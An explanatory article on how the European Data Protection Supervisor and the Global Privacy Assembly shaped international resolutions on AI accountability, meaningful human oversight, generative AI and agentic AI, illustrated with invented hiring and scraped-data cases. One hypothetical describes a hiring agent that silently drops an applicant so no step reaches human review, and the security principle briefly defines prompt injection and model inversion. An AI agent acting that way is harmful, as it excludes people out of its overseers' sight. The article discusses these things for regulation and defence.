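# The European Data Protection Supervisor and international resolutions on AI

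## The EDPS, the Global Privacy Assembly and what a resolution is

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the independent authority that supervises how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data. It also advises them on data protection, and since 2024 it has had further duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The EDPS drafts and supports joint positions on AI with privacy regulators from other countries, mainly in the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) but also in the G7 roundtable, a smaller yearly meeting that began in 2021. The GPA is the worldwide association of data protection authorities, which are independent public bodies that enforce privacy and data protection law in their jurisdictions.

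The EDPS supervises around 80 bodies, from the European Commission to agencies such as Europol and the border agency Frontex. Its strategy paper for the AI Act, *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), reports the results of a voluntary 2025 survey of these bodies, which were using or developing more than a hundred AI systems. The high-risk uses were concentrated in policing, borders and justice, and in recruitment. Generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned from large datasets, had become a dominant technology.

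The AI Act gives the EDPS two new jobs. As market surveillance authority, it checks AI systems that the EU institutions already use. As notified body, it examines certain high-risk systems before they enter service. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026), an address to a European Parliament working group, EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski said these notably include systems for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. He stressed that his office still supervises any personal data that such systems process. A face recognition tool at an EU agency could therefore come before the EDPS three times, under two laws. The EDPS admits that acting as both notified body and market surveillance authority creates a problem of impartiality. It set up a separate AI unit in October 2024, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a strict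 "functional separation" between its AI Act work and its data protection work. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Eunews reported a provisional deal between the Council and the Parliament to delay them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside products.

People often confuse the EDPS with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), partly because the EDPS provides the EDPB's secretariat and employs its staff. The EDPB is a separate body made up of the national data protection authorities and the EDPS, and it explains that the secretariat's staff take instructions only from the EDPB's Chair. It also has a different job, which is to keep the application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consistent across countries. Wiewiórowski said bluntly that the EDPB has no role in enforcing the AI Act.

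These powers don't extend to the companies that build AI models, because national authorities apply the GDPR to private developers. The EDPS can act only on the institution that buys or runs a product, so its Microsoft 365 investigation examined the European Commission's use of the software. Some of the tools the institutions run are commercial products, however, which gives the EDPS an interest in what other regulators demand of the vendors. In its AI Act strategy, the EDPS gives more modest reasons for its international work, namely exchanging knowledge and monitoring new trends. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), which the EDPS co-signed, gives a broader reason: companies offer AI services online and worldwide, so authorities under quite different laws face many of the same problems.

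### How the GPA adopts a resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) had over 140 member authorities from more than 90 countries in 2025, according to FPF's *GPA 2025* (2025). It was formerly called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners. To join, an authority must be a public body with a legal basis, supervise privacy or data protection law as one of its main tasks, and have adequate powers and independence. The law it enforces must also be compatible with the main international privacy and data protection instruments. The GPA's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) admitted the newest members, from Singapore, Jamaica, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia. An elected Executive Committee runs the association between meetings. In 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, chaired it, and the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines supplied the secretariat.

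Members vote on resolutions at a closed session held once a year, which only they and accredited observers may attend. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Document Archive* shows that the association has voted on resolutions routinely since 2003. The Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) set out the steps a draft goes through.

A member or working group sponsors a resolution by submitting a draft at least eight weeks before the session. At least four other members, if possible from different regions and legal traditions, must co-sponsor it. The draft then goes to all members for amendments. At the session, the sponsor answers questions, and the members debate the text and try to reach consensus. If they can't, a majority of the votes cast decides, not counting abstentions. Each country has one vote, however many authorities it sends. Any member can have its dissent noted in the adopted text.

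A member can therefore relate to a resolution in three ways. A sponsor initiated the text and was responsible for it. A co-sponsor put its name to the text but may not have helped write it. Any other member belongs to the body that adopted the resolution, and if the decision was made by consensus, there may be no record of that member's view. Members that belong to international organisations cannot vote unless the GPA granted them a vote at accreditation. This rule may cover the EDPS, which belongs to the EU rather than to a country. If it does, the EDPS's vote depends on the terms of its admission. The EDPS can sponsor resolutions either way, because the rules give that right to all members.

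### What a resolution can do

A resolution has no legal force. The GPA has no legal status either, and according to its rules there is "no compelling need in the short-term" to give it one. The Executive Committee is responsible for ensuring that members apply resolutions, but it has no power under the rules to compel them. For a year after adoption, the sponsor provides a contact point for questions about implementation. Members are only "encouraged" to tell the secretariat what they have done at home.

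A resolution can still matter if authorities use it to interpret binding laws. Privacy statutes leave many terms open to interpretation. For example, many statutes give people some protection against decisions made by a machine alone, but don't say how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as made by the machine alone. In 2024 the GPA's members working on AI set out to agree on what "meaningful human review" requires, which led to a resolution in 2025. A national authority that adopts the resolution's interpretation can apply it when using its ordinary powers under the statute, including fines.

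There is little early evidence on whether authorities act on these resolutions. A year after the GPA adopted a resolution on generative AI in 2023, its AI working group surveyed its own members, about forty authorities interested enough in AI to have joined, on how they were implementing it. Sixteen replied. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024), only a small number had done any specific work on the topic.

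Enforcement offers another route. If regulators in twenty countries expect the same things of a developer, they can share findings and make the same demands, and cooperation on enforcement is one of the GPA's purposes. Authorities also act together without a GPA vote. The EDPS's *International conferences* includes a joint statement by 61 of them on AI systems that generate realistic images of identifiable people without their consent. But a joint statement is only a warning, and an authority with jurisdiction over the company still has to open a case. The EDPS never has jurisdiction over a private developer acting on its own account.

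Advising legislators is probably the route that suits the EDPS best, since advising the EU institutions is part of its legal mandate. Together with the EDPB, it has already given an opinion on the proposal to amend the AI Act. In such opinions it can cite a position shared by authorities on several continents, which is harder to dismiss as one office's preference. The GPA plans for its texts to be used this way. In a November 2026 resolution on AI in education, which the CNIL's *AI and Education* summarises, members undertook to promote the text to policymakers and stress the need for a legal framework. Such influence is hard to trace because legislators need not say where they got an idea.

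### The 2018 declaration

The GPA's work on AI starts with the *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which dates from when the GPA was still called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners. The commissioners had first discussed AI and robotics two years earlier in Marrakesh. They adopted the declaration in Brussels on 23 October 2018, in a closed session that brought together nearly a hundred authorities, according to the Council of Europe's *Annual global conference of data protection authorities*.

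The EDPS co-hosted the conference with the Bulgarian data protection authority, taking the lead, and was also an author of the declaration. According to the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *The highlights*, no EU institution had hosted the event before in its almost 40 years. The day after the vote, Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EDPS, opened the public part in the European Parliament before more than a thousand delegates, with digital ethics as the theme. The declaration's first page lists three authors, the French authority (CNIL), the EDPS and the Italian authority (Garante), followed by fourteen co-sponsors, including the authorities of Canada, Mexico, Argentina, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Germany and the United Kingdom. The EDPS therefore led the declaration jointly with two national authorities, and the document does not rank the three.

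(The GPA returned to Brussels in November 2026, but this time the EDPS was not the host. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026) gives that role in the closed session to the GPA's own Chair and Executive Committee, and Global Privacy Assembly (2026) thanks the European Commission and the EDPB for their support.)

The declaration has six principles:

1. Fairness and respect for human rights. Organisations should use AI in line with its original purpose, and should not use data in ways incompatible with the reason they collected it. They should weigh the effects on groups and society as well as on the individual.
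2. Continued vigilance and accountability. Accountability is the duty to comply with data protection rules and to be able to show it. The means include audits, continuous monitoring and impact assessments, and responsibility extends along the whole chain of those involved.
3. Transparency and intelligibility. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should learn enough about its purpose and effects to allow "overall human control". Organisations should make their systems auditable.
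4. Ethics by design. Developers should build privacy into a system from the start and make it the default. They should document the expected effects on people at the outset and again as the system changes.
5. Empowerment of individuals. People keep their rights to information, access, objection and erasure. Where the law gives them a right not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine takes alone, authorities should guarantee it; where the law does not, people should at least be able to challenge the decision.
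6. Reduction of unlawful bias and discrimination. The means include research into technical remedies, accurate and up-to-date data, and specific guidance.

Much of this was already in EU law through the GDPR, including limits on purpose, accountability, privacy by design and the rights of individuals. The concern with groups and society goes beyond the usual focus on individuals and their data, as does the suggestion of independent ethics committees. Because the text had to suit many legal systems, the fifth principle includes the European right only "where applicable" and provides a weaker right elsewhere. The commissioners recognised a need for "boundaries on certain uses" of AI but did not say which uses should be off limits.

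The commissioners also called for common international principles for governing AI, to be worked out with competition and consumer protection regulators, and put the declaration out for public consultation. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, replied in January 2019. According to Mondaq's *CIPL Submits Comments to ICDPPC Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection* (2019), the centre shared many of the commissioners' views on the six principles and added recommendations.

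### The AI working group

The declaration's most lasting result was a permanent Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence. Its mandate is to promote understanding of and respect for the six principles among the governments, standards bodies, designers, researchers, companies and users involved in developing AI. The group also develops further guidance and reports regularly to the closed session. Its observers include the Council of Europe, the OECD and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

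The group started work in early 2019. In July 2023 its co-chairs were the CNIL and the EDPS, two of the three authorities that wrote the declaration. By October 2024 Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had joined them as co-chair, and by July 2025 so had Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner, as the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) shows. The EDPS remained a co-chair throughout and also ran the secretariat. As secretariat, it maintains a repository of policy documents on AI, open to all GPA members and observers, and collects new material for it.

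The group hands the drafting of each project to volunteers. The British authority led the work on AI in employment, with Germany and Italy. The Canadian authority led the work on human review, supported by Mexico and Italy, and the CNIL led the follow-up on generative AI with Korea. The 2023 report attributes the original draft resolution on generative AI to the group as a whole. None of the three reports names the EDPS as a project leader. As co-chair and secretariat, the EDPS is well placed to influence the drafts, but the reports do not show it doing so. Its role in any particular resolution has to be established from that resolution's list of sponsors.

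The group is short of people. The pandemic disrupted its first programme, and in 2021 the group cut the plan back to four priorities. It wanted one leader and five contributors for the follow-up report on generative AI, but the Global Privacy Assembly recorded that the group's members did not have the resources to supply them, so it used the survey of members instead. Two other projects, on authorities' ability to audit AI systems and on discrimination in insurance, had no leader in October 2024 and still had none in July 2025, when the group moved both into its next work plan.

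## Accountability and human oversight: the resolutions of 2020, 2025 and 2026

The first work programme of the GPA's AI working group included a statement on why humans must be accountable and liable for AI systems. The group surveyed the GPA's members on the subject in May and June 2020, and the GPA adopted a resolution in October. The main sponsors were the authorities of Hong Kong, Colombia, Germany and the United Kingdom. The 13 co-sponsors included the EDPS and the authorities of Canada, Italy, Mexico and the Philippines.

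The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines accountability as both compliance and proof of compliance, through measures that are "appropriate, practicable, systematic and effective". When an authority suspects that a system is biased, the duty to prove compliance means that the organisation has to produce its tests and records, so the authority does not have to prove the breach from outside. An organisation that has no such records has already failed in this duty. Organisations are accountable to the people their decisions affect as well as to regulators.

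The members also affirmed that responsibility for what an AI system does stays with human actors, so blaming the algorithm is not an excuse. They wanted the obligations to cover both the organisations that develop AI and those that use it, but they did not divide the responsibility between them. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model that turns out to discriminate, both the bank and the vendor are accountable, but the resolution gives little guidance on how much each should bear. The survey was slightly more specific about what should determine an organisation's accountability, with 84% of respondents choosing the size of the system's effect on human rights and half choosing how far the organisation had been involved in designing it.

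### The twelve measures and the survey behind them

The resolution lists twelve measures for organisations that develop or use AI. Grouped by what they do, they are:

- Checks before use. The organisation assesses the possible effects on human rights, including privacy, and tests the system for accuracy, reliability, robustness and security. The tests should look for bias in the data as well as in the system.
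- Evidence. It keeps records from the impact assessment through to everyday use, makes the system auditable, and stands ready to show a data protection authority how it complies.
- Openness. It discloses that it uses AI, what data goes in and what logic the system follows, and it publishes the results of its impact assessment.
- Remedies. People can ask for a plain explanation of an automated decision and for a human to intervene. There is an identifiable person who hears their concerns and can set off an evaluation of the process.
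- Vigilance once the system is running. Humans monitor its performance and fix problems promptly, there is a channel for reporting breaches and serious risks, and the organisation discusses the wider social and economic effects with outsiders such as academics and campaign groups.

Of the 38 members that had replied to the survey, 68% had no laws or guidelines specific to accountability in the use of AI. The working group asked about 14 possible measures. Most respondents rated 13 of them important or very important, and they saw little difference between what developers and users should do. The exception was making directors or officers personally liable when an AI system fails, which only about half rated important. But only a minority thought the organisations in their own jurisdictions were ready for most of the 14 measures. Cooperating with an authority's investigation scored highest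 for readiness, at 79%, but it requires nothing specific to AI.

Most of the 13 popular measures reached the final list, and several became stronger. The "ethical" impact assessment became a human rights impact assessment, which an authority can check against the law. Testing for robustness and reliability grew to include accuracy, security and bias. But changes to three of the measures weakened or narrowed the list.

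The working group had planned a statement on accountability and liability, but the GPA adopted one on accountability. Liability was dropped from the list of what organisations should do, although 55% of respondents had thought organisations ready for it, and certification moved to a separate paragraph aimed at governments, standards bodies and others. A likely reason is that an organisation can't hold itself liable or accredit itself, but that doesn't explain why liability is also missing from the requests to governments. Those requests only encourage governments to consider whether their data protection laws need to spell out accountability for AI, whereas 68% of respondents had called legislative change the most important thing governments could do.

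The third change is that human oversight of automated decisions, which was in the survey, has no direct counterpart among the twelve measures. The closest measures are general monitoring of the system and human intervention "upon request", which people are unlikely to ask for if they don't know that a machine turned them down.

The members urged organisations to "consider implementing" the twelve measures, so an organisation that considered all twelve and rejected them would have done what the members asked. In the next paragraph of the resolution, the members went further and urged organisations to implement measures that suit the risk to human rights, but they didn't name any. An authority that wants to rely on the resolution therefore has to combine the two requests, by arguing that the twelve measures are the suitable ones for a risky system.

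The soft wording is defensible because most of the respondents had no specific rules to build on, and twelve firm demands would make little sense for a low-risk tool such as a spam filter. The wording also matters less in the EU, where the GDPR already requires some of the measures, such as impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. The resolution was probably more useful in countries without similar laws.

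### What makes human oversight meaningful

In September 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) addressed what a person overseeing AI-related decisions must be able to do, since almost any organisation can assign someone to the role. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada submitted the GPA's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) on behalf of the AI working group. The EDPS was again one of 13 co-sponsors, as were the group's other three co-chairs, the authorities of France, Korea and Hong Kong. The Italian authority supported Canada in the preparatory work but is not listed as a co-sponsor.

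The resolution distinguishes human oversight from human review, terms that people often use interchangeably. Oversight covers the whole decision process. Review is one part of it, in which someone re-examines a decision already made and the affected person can give their side. An organisation could offer an excellent review to the few people who complain but have no oversight of its other decisions.

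The quality of oversight has legal consequences wherever people have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. The members considered a decision fully automated if human oversight of it is not sufficient and meaningful. On that reading, a company can't avoid the right by having someone approve decisions without properly reviewing them. FPF pointed out that this was the only one of the GPA's three 2025 resolutions to acknowledge such a right, which in the EU comes from Article 22 of the GDPR.

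Six considerations bear on whether oversight is meaningful:

1. Agency. The overseer has real control, decides independently and need not fear repercussions.
2. Clarity of role. The overseer knows whether the job is to assess a decision the system has made, to accept, reject or change a recommendation, or to treat the output as one input among many.
3. Knowledge and expertise. The overseer knows the subject well enough to judge the decision, and the system well enough to recognise when its output needs extra scrutiny.
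4. Resources. These include enough time, a reasonable workload, information about the training data and the system's logic, and colleagues to consult. Sometimes the overseer should also be able to put questions to the person affected.
5. Timing and effectiveness. The overseer can step in before the decision has had its effect on the person.
6. Evaluation and accountability. The organisation judges overseers on how diligently they did the task, whatever the outcome of the decision, and it remains accountable for that outcome itself.

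The last of these stops an organisation from putting a junior employee in the process mainly to have someone to blame. The members set no threshold for any of the six. They wrote that "some or all" of them may affect whether oversight is meaningful, but gave no minimum time per case and no way to weigh an overseer's good training against an impossible workload. An authority has to make that judgement in each case.

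The main psychological obstacle is automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's decisions too much. A related one is anchoring, where people's judgement is biased towards the first information they see. The members recommended training overseers to recognise such biases and telling them which of their own knowledge and experience to draw on. Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily cure it, so the recommendation on testing may be more useful. In what the resolution calls "secret shopping", an organisation gives its overseers wrong decisions to find out whether they notice.

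If overseers overturn one decision in 500, either the system is very good or nobody is paying attention. The organisation can use planted errors to find out which, because it knows in advance that those decisions are wrong. The members also recommended looking for patterns in the decisions that overseers reject and in the errors they miss.

The resolution says that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a system that is badly designed, used for the wrong purpose or otherwise fundamentally flawed. The organisation first has to decide whether AI is appropriate for the task, and then whether the particular system works. The members also accepted that some processes produce decisions too fast, or in too great a number, for anyone to monitor each one, and suggested alternatives for these cases, such as checking samples.

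Sampling can show whether a process works in general, but it does not help a person whose case falls outside the sample. By the members' definition, the decision about that person seems to be fully automated, and where the law gives a right against such decisions, that right should apply. The members did not say this explicitly, and an organisation could easily read the passage on sampling as permission to stop reviewing individual cases.

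According to a note at the end of the text, the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and handles many privacy cases, abstained. The note gives no reason. FPF found no other abstention in the public documents on the three 2025 resolutions and described their adoption as "quasi-unanimous". The home regulator of many of the largest AI vendors has therefore not endorsed the shared interpretation, although it did not vote against it. The effect is limited because the resolution is mostly about organisations that use AI to make decisions. An employer in France, for example, answers to the French authority wherever its software comes from.

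### An invented example: ranking job applicants

Recruitment is a good test of both resolutions. The EU institutions reported it to the EDPS as one of their high-risk uses of AI, and regulators elsewhere are already dealing with it. *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis* (2026) announced that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, had sent a company a warning about the possible use of an AI tool to screen and assess CVs. The following case is invented.

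An EU agency receives 1,200 applications for ten posts. It buys a system, trained on the agency's past hires, that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A human resources officer receives the ranked list and has two working days to approve it. She opens the top 60 files, finds the choices sensible and approves the list, and the software emails a rejection to everyone else. One applicant is a well-qualified accountant who spent four years caring for a parent. Few of the agency's past hires had a gap in their careers, so the system scores him 41 and ranks him 700th.

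The 2020 resolution helps most before any of this happens. A good impact assessment and a proper test for bias might have revealed that the system marks people down for career breaks. But suppose the agency tested only for differences by sex and nationality, and found none. It has kept its records, told applicants that it uses AI and named a contact person. The accountant writes to that person and asks for a human to intervene. The officer opens his file, sees the 41 at the top of the page, reads for a minute and confirms the rejection. The agency has now done everything that concerns him on the 2020 list, which sets no standard for how good the intervention has to be.

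The same check falls short of the 2025 considerations in several ways. The officer had about 15 working hours for 1,200 files, or 45 seconds each, so she couldn't have read them all. She read only the files that the system scored highly, so she could catch a weak candidate with a high score but never a strong candidate with a low one. The second kind of mistake hurt the accountant. The emails went out before anyone had looked at his file. When she did look at it, she saw the score first, which risks anchoring her judgment.

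Suppose the agency also requires her to justify in writing any change to the ranking, but not a decision to leave it alone. Part of the resolution's advice could lead an organisation to do this, because the members recommended that overseers document their decisions, "particularly" when they reject the system's decision. Such records help to reveal patterns of error. But if only disagreement requires paperwork, a busy officer has a reason to agree, so the agency would do better to ask for a short reason either way.

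The agency could expose the problem quickly with a secret shopping test, by planting ten weak applications with high scores and ten strong ones with low scores. The officer might catch eight of the weak ones, because they are in the pile she reads, but she will catch none of the strong ones. More training wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the process and not in her diligence. Instead, the agency could have her read a random selection from the bottom of the list, hide the scores until she has formed a view, and hold back the rejections until she has finished. If she then finds many good candidates at the bottom, the system is unsuitable, and the agency should stop using it for recruitment.

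The data protection regulation that the EDPS enforces at EU institutions has its own version of the right against fully automated decisions. If the EDPS applied the 2025 interpretation, it could treat the accountant's rejection as fully automated despite the officer's approval. The EDPS would find it awkward to argue for a weaker standard because it co-sponsored the text. In 2023, the members had also stressed that people should be able to obtain a recorded, meaningful human review of employment decisions.

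### The 2026 resolution on agentic AI

Both resolutions assume that there is a decision that a person can review. This is less clear with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools, with little human intervention. According to the CNIL, the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) adopted a resolution on agentic AI at its Brussels meeting of 16 to 19 November 2026. The CNIL's summary does not give the resolution's terms or sponsors, so it does not establish what part the EDPS played or how far the members went beyond their 2025 position.

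The subject was not new to them. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, wrote in GSMA's *Reflections from the 47th Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul* that the 2025 meeting had a strong focus on agentic AI, though none of that year's three resolutions was specifically about it. In Brussels the open programme included a session on what companies should do about agents. The announcement of it, IAPP's *Governance in the Age of Agentic AI*, starts from the premise that compliance structures built for static systems and human oversight often struggle. (The IAPP is a professional association for people who work in privacy.)

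For example, suppose the invented agency replaces its ranking system with an agent that reads the applications, looks people up online, emails them about missing documents, books interviews and sends the rejections. One hiring decision then becomes thousands of small actions. The agent might write to one applicant about a missing diploma and silently drop another with the same gap. By the time the officer sees a shortlist, the agent has already excluded the second applicant, and no single step looked important enough to need human review.

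One recommendation from 2025 applies fairly well to agents. The members suggested designing systems to flag decisions above a certain level of risk for mandatory human intervention before those decisions take effect. Some organisations already work this way. *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* (최, 2026) reports on a survey of 15 organisations that develop or use AI, which Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, presented at a meeting of Korea's privacy authority. The organisations generally had a human give final approval to an agent's high-impact actions, such as payments, changes to personal data, transfers to outsiders and changes to access rights. In some cases a separate system, rather than the AI model, controlled what personal data the agent could access or send out.

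Requiring approval at the important steps would stop the agency's agent from sending rejections by itself. It wouldn't catch an applicant the agent never wrote to, because an omission doesn't trigger a request for approval. And if the officer receives 200 requests a day, automation bias returns, with less context for each request. Sampling the agent's logs would help if the agency keeps them. Six of the 15 organisations were unsure how long to keep conversation records and an agent's long-term memory.

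Eight of the 15 Korean organisations were uncertain about who is responsible, more than named any other uncertainty. An agent may run on one company's model, inside a second company's service, and use a third company's tools. The 2020 resolution makes developers and users accountable but does not divide responsibility between them, an omission that matters more when three or more companies are involved. Kim recommended that guidelines specify how the developer, the service provider and the provider of outside tools should share responsibility, and which tasks an agent may perform without human approval. Korea's privacy authority planned to use the findings in guidance on agentic AI at the end of 2026.

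## Data protection principles applied to generative AI: the 2023 resolution

At its meeting in Bermuda in October 2023, the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) adopted a resolution on generative AI, this time led by the EDPS. The *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) lists the EDPS as its only sponsor, with 19 co-sponsors that include authorities from every G7 country except the United States. The French authority, the CNIL, also took part in the drafting, according to its *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023).

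The members' central claim, made in the preamble, is that existing data protection laws apply to generative AI, "even as different jurisdictions continue to develop AI-specific laws and policies". The AI Act was still a draft at the time, and a developer could have argued that regulators should wait for it. If the members are right, an authority can investigate a chatbot under the law it already enforces. Data protection laws cover only personal data, so the claim does not extend authorities' powers to copyright, for example. The members also welcomed a statement on generative AI that the G7 authorities had issued in June 2023.

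### The nine principles

The resolution addresses developers, providers and deployers but does not define these terms. Broadly, a developer builds a system, a provider puts it on the market and a deployer uses it. One company can have all three roles, and most of the duties apply to every role.

1. Lawful basis. An organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data even if anyone can read the data online. Where the law requires it, the organisation must identify that ground at the outset for each of four activities: collecting data, training and testing, people's interactions with the system, and the content it generates. Developers must establish that a system is legal and safe before they launch it.
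2. Purpose. Organisations must have a specific and legitimate purpose and stay within what people would reasonably expect. They must not build or run a system with considerable potential for unfair, unethical or discriminatory treatment.
3. Data minimisation. They should collect and keep only the personal data they need. They must not train on personal data unless the purpose requires it and they have first done an impact assessment, a documented study of the risks to people.
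4. Accuracy. They must filter false or misleading information out of the data. Developers must not make unsupported claims about the accuracy of their systems.
5. Transparency. Deployers must explain how, when and why personal data went into training. Providers must tell deployers about the privacy risks. Anyone who uses a system to help make decisions must tell the people affected.
6. Security. Organisations must guard against attacks specific to generative AI. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. In model inversion, an attacker extracts training data from the model.
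7. Privacy by design and by default. They should assess the risks at every stage of a system's life. A major new function, such as accepting images as well as text, counts as a new stage.
8. Rights. They must make sure that people are informed about the use of their data. Where the law gives people rights to access, correct or erase their data, or to avoid significant automated decisions, organisations must make those rights usable.
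9. Accountability. As in the 2020 resolution, they must be able to demonstrate that they comply. They should document how a model works and what data trained it before they release it, and should allow outside audits.

The fifth principle is hard for deployers to follow. A school that uses a commercial chatbot did not collect the training data, so it can describe the data only if the developer has already done so. The members wanted datasets to be documented, but said only that organisations "should" provide the documentation.

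The EDPS later warned in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) that the three roles of developer, provider and deployer do not correspond to the roles in data protection law. That law places the main duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. An authority therefore has to work out who the controller is before it can enforce most of these principles.

The word "must" appears throughout the nine principles, often with a qualification such as "where provided by law". A resolution has no legal force, so a "must" is binding only where a national statute already contains the duty. The final commitments, which mostly concern the members' own conduct, use softer verbs. Members committed to enforcing existing law and to sharing developments with each other, but they only "aim to advocate" on new legislation, "consider" presenting a report on their work a year later,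 and "encourage" companies to train their staff. None of the commitments on enforcement has a deadline or a target, so it would be hard to show that a member had broken one.

### Scraped pages and very large datasets

In a hypothetical case, a dentist wrote about his depression on a public forum in 2012, under his own name. Ten years later, a developer scraped the forum and millions of other web pages (copied them with software) and trained a language model on them.

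Under the resolution, a developer can't justify taking a post simply because anyone could read it. The resolution doesn't specify which legal ground would be enough, and national laws differ on this. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members*, Canadian authorities were investigating ChatGPT after a complaint that its maker, OpenAI, had collected personal information without consent. In the EU, consent is not the usual ground because, as the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) explains, scrapers have no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually can't ask them.

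Private developers in the EU therefore tend to rely on legitimate interest. To do so, a developer must have a lawful and real interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The EDPB gives examples of how this last condition, the balancing test, might apply. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, without any safeguards, fails the test, while one that trains a text model may generally pass if it uses only pages that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits how much the model memorises and helps people exercise their rights.

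The dentist's case falls between these two. If the forum blocked scrapers and forbade the use of its posts for AI, he could not reasonably have expected a developer to collect his post. The post also concerns his health, and the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB thinks a court ruling on search engines may help developers who collect such data by accident. They would have to filter it out beforehand, delete whatever they find afterwards and stop the model from revealing the rest.

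*Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, concludes that the bar for developers remains high. EU governments want to give them more certainty. In October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position on a change to the GDPR that would expressly let developers rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI. The privacy campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' profits would then typically override people's rights. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), however, the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legal ground itself. The dentist could also still object, and a developer that found his post would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. The change is not yet law, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

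The EDPB and EDPS (2026) had already told legislators that no special provision was necessary, because the current rules allow legitimate interest to be used for AI in some cases. This is consistent with the 2023 resolution. If existing law applies to generative AI, developers can't claim to be exempt from it, but legislators also have less reason to write separate rules for them.

Under data minimisation, the resolution limits training to personal data that the purpose requires, but it does not explain whether to apply this limit to each record or to the dataset as a whole. The model would almost certainly work as well without the dentist's post, or without nearly any other single page, but a developer that removed every such page would have almost nothing left to train on. The limit also depends on how broadly the developer defines the purpose, since almost any text looks useful for a model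 meant to discuss anything.

The EDPB accepts that data minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. It asks developers to decide before they start which kinds of data they don't need, and to leave out sources such as social networks used mainly by children. This is workable, but it shifts attention from how much personal data a developer takes to which kinds. The EDPS is more sceptical of large datasets, and advises EU institutions that more data does not necessarily produce better results. In one of its examples, an institution that wants to train a coding assistant might use statistical analysis to show the minimum amount of data it needs. A developer of a general model would find this much harder, because it can't list in advance everything the model will have to do.

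### False statements and requests for erasure

Suppose someone now asks the model about the dentist, and it generates the false claim that he lost his licence for fraud, which appears nowhere in the training data. The members recognised that a model can produce such falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even after training on good data. Filtering the training data, the firmest duty under the accuracy principle, is therefore not enough to prevent them. The members also recommended filtering and monitoring the outputs and further adjusting the model, but set no acceptable error rate. Whether the dentist can demand a correction depends on national law.

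The EDPB says that if a developer expects its model to produce personal data, that output should meet the accuracy principle too. It does not accept the objection that there is nothing to correct because the model generates text and doesn't look facts up in a file. The EDPS describes a similar case, in which an institution's chatbot gives false information about an employee's career. The institution searches its data, can't find the source of the error and tells the employee that it can't correct it. The employee then sends a transcript with the exact prompts, and the institution adds an instruction that stops the model from repeating the claim.

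This approach is practical, but it places much of the work on the person harmed, who has to find the false statement and supply the evidence. It also suppresses one output without changing what the model has learned, so a differently worded question might produce the claim again. Unlike the employee, the dentist may never see the answers his patients get from the model.

Erasure is harder still. If the dentist asks the developer to delete his data, he could mean the copy of his post in the training dataset, whatever the model has memorised from it, or the answers the model gives about him. The resolution includes a right to erasure where the law provides one, but does not distinguish between these three. Deleting the post from the dataset is fairly simple once he has identified it, but this only affects models the developer trains later. The EDPB concedes that developers can't easily remove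 personal data from an already trained model with present techniques.

According to the EDPS, an organisation that deletes a person's data doesn't need to alter a model trained on it unless the model contains the data or someone could use the model to infer it. In that case, the organisation may have to retrain the model. The EDPS rejects the argument that deletion would harm performance, because removing one person's data from a huge dataset is unlikely to make a difference. It sees the main obstacles as technical difficulty and the computing power required.

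Most developers would consider it disproportionate to retrain a large model for one dentist, and output filters are the obvious substitute. The EDPB expects such filters for sensitive data and treats unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) as a longer-term option. A filter gives the dentist much of what he wants if the developer controls all access to the model, but less if the developer has published the model for download, because users can then run it without the filter.

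### From the interim report to the imagery statement

The EDPS is not among the sixteen respondents to the survey for the working group's 2024 interim report, although the report describes EDPS guidance. Eleven authorities or groups of authorities had published relevant guidance, and Kenya's authority had named the GPA resolution and advised organisations to follow it. But much of the other guidance predates the resolution, so it can't have resulted from it. Guernsey's dates from May 2023, New Zealand's from June and September 2023, and Hong Kong's first guidance on AI from 2021.

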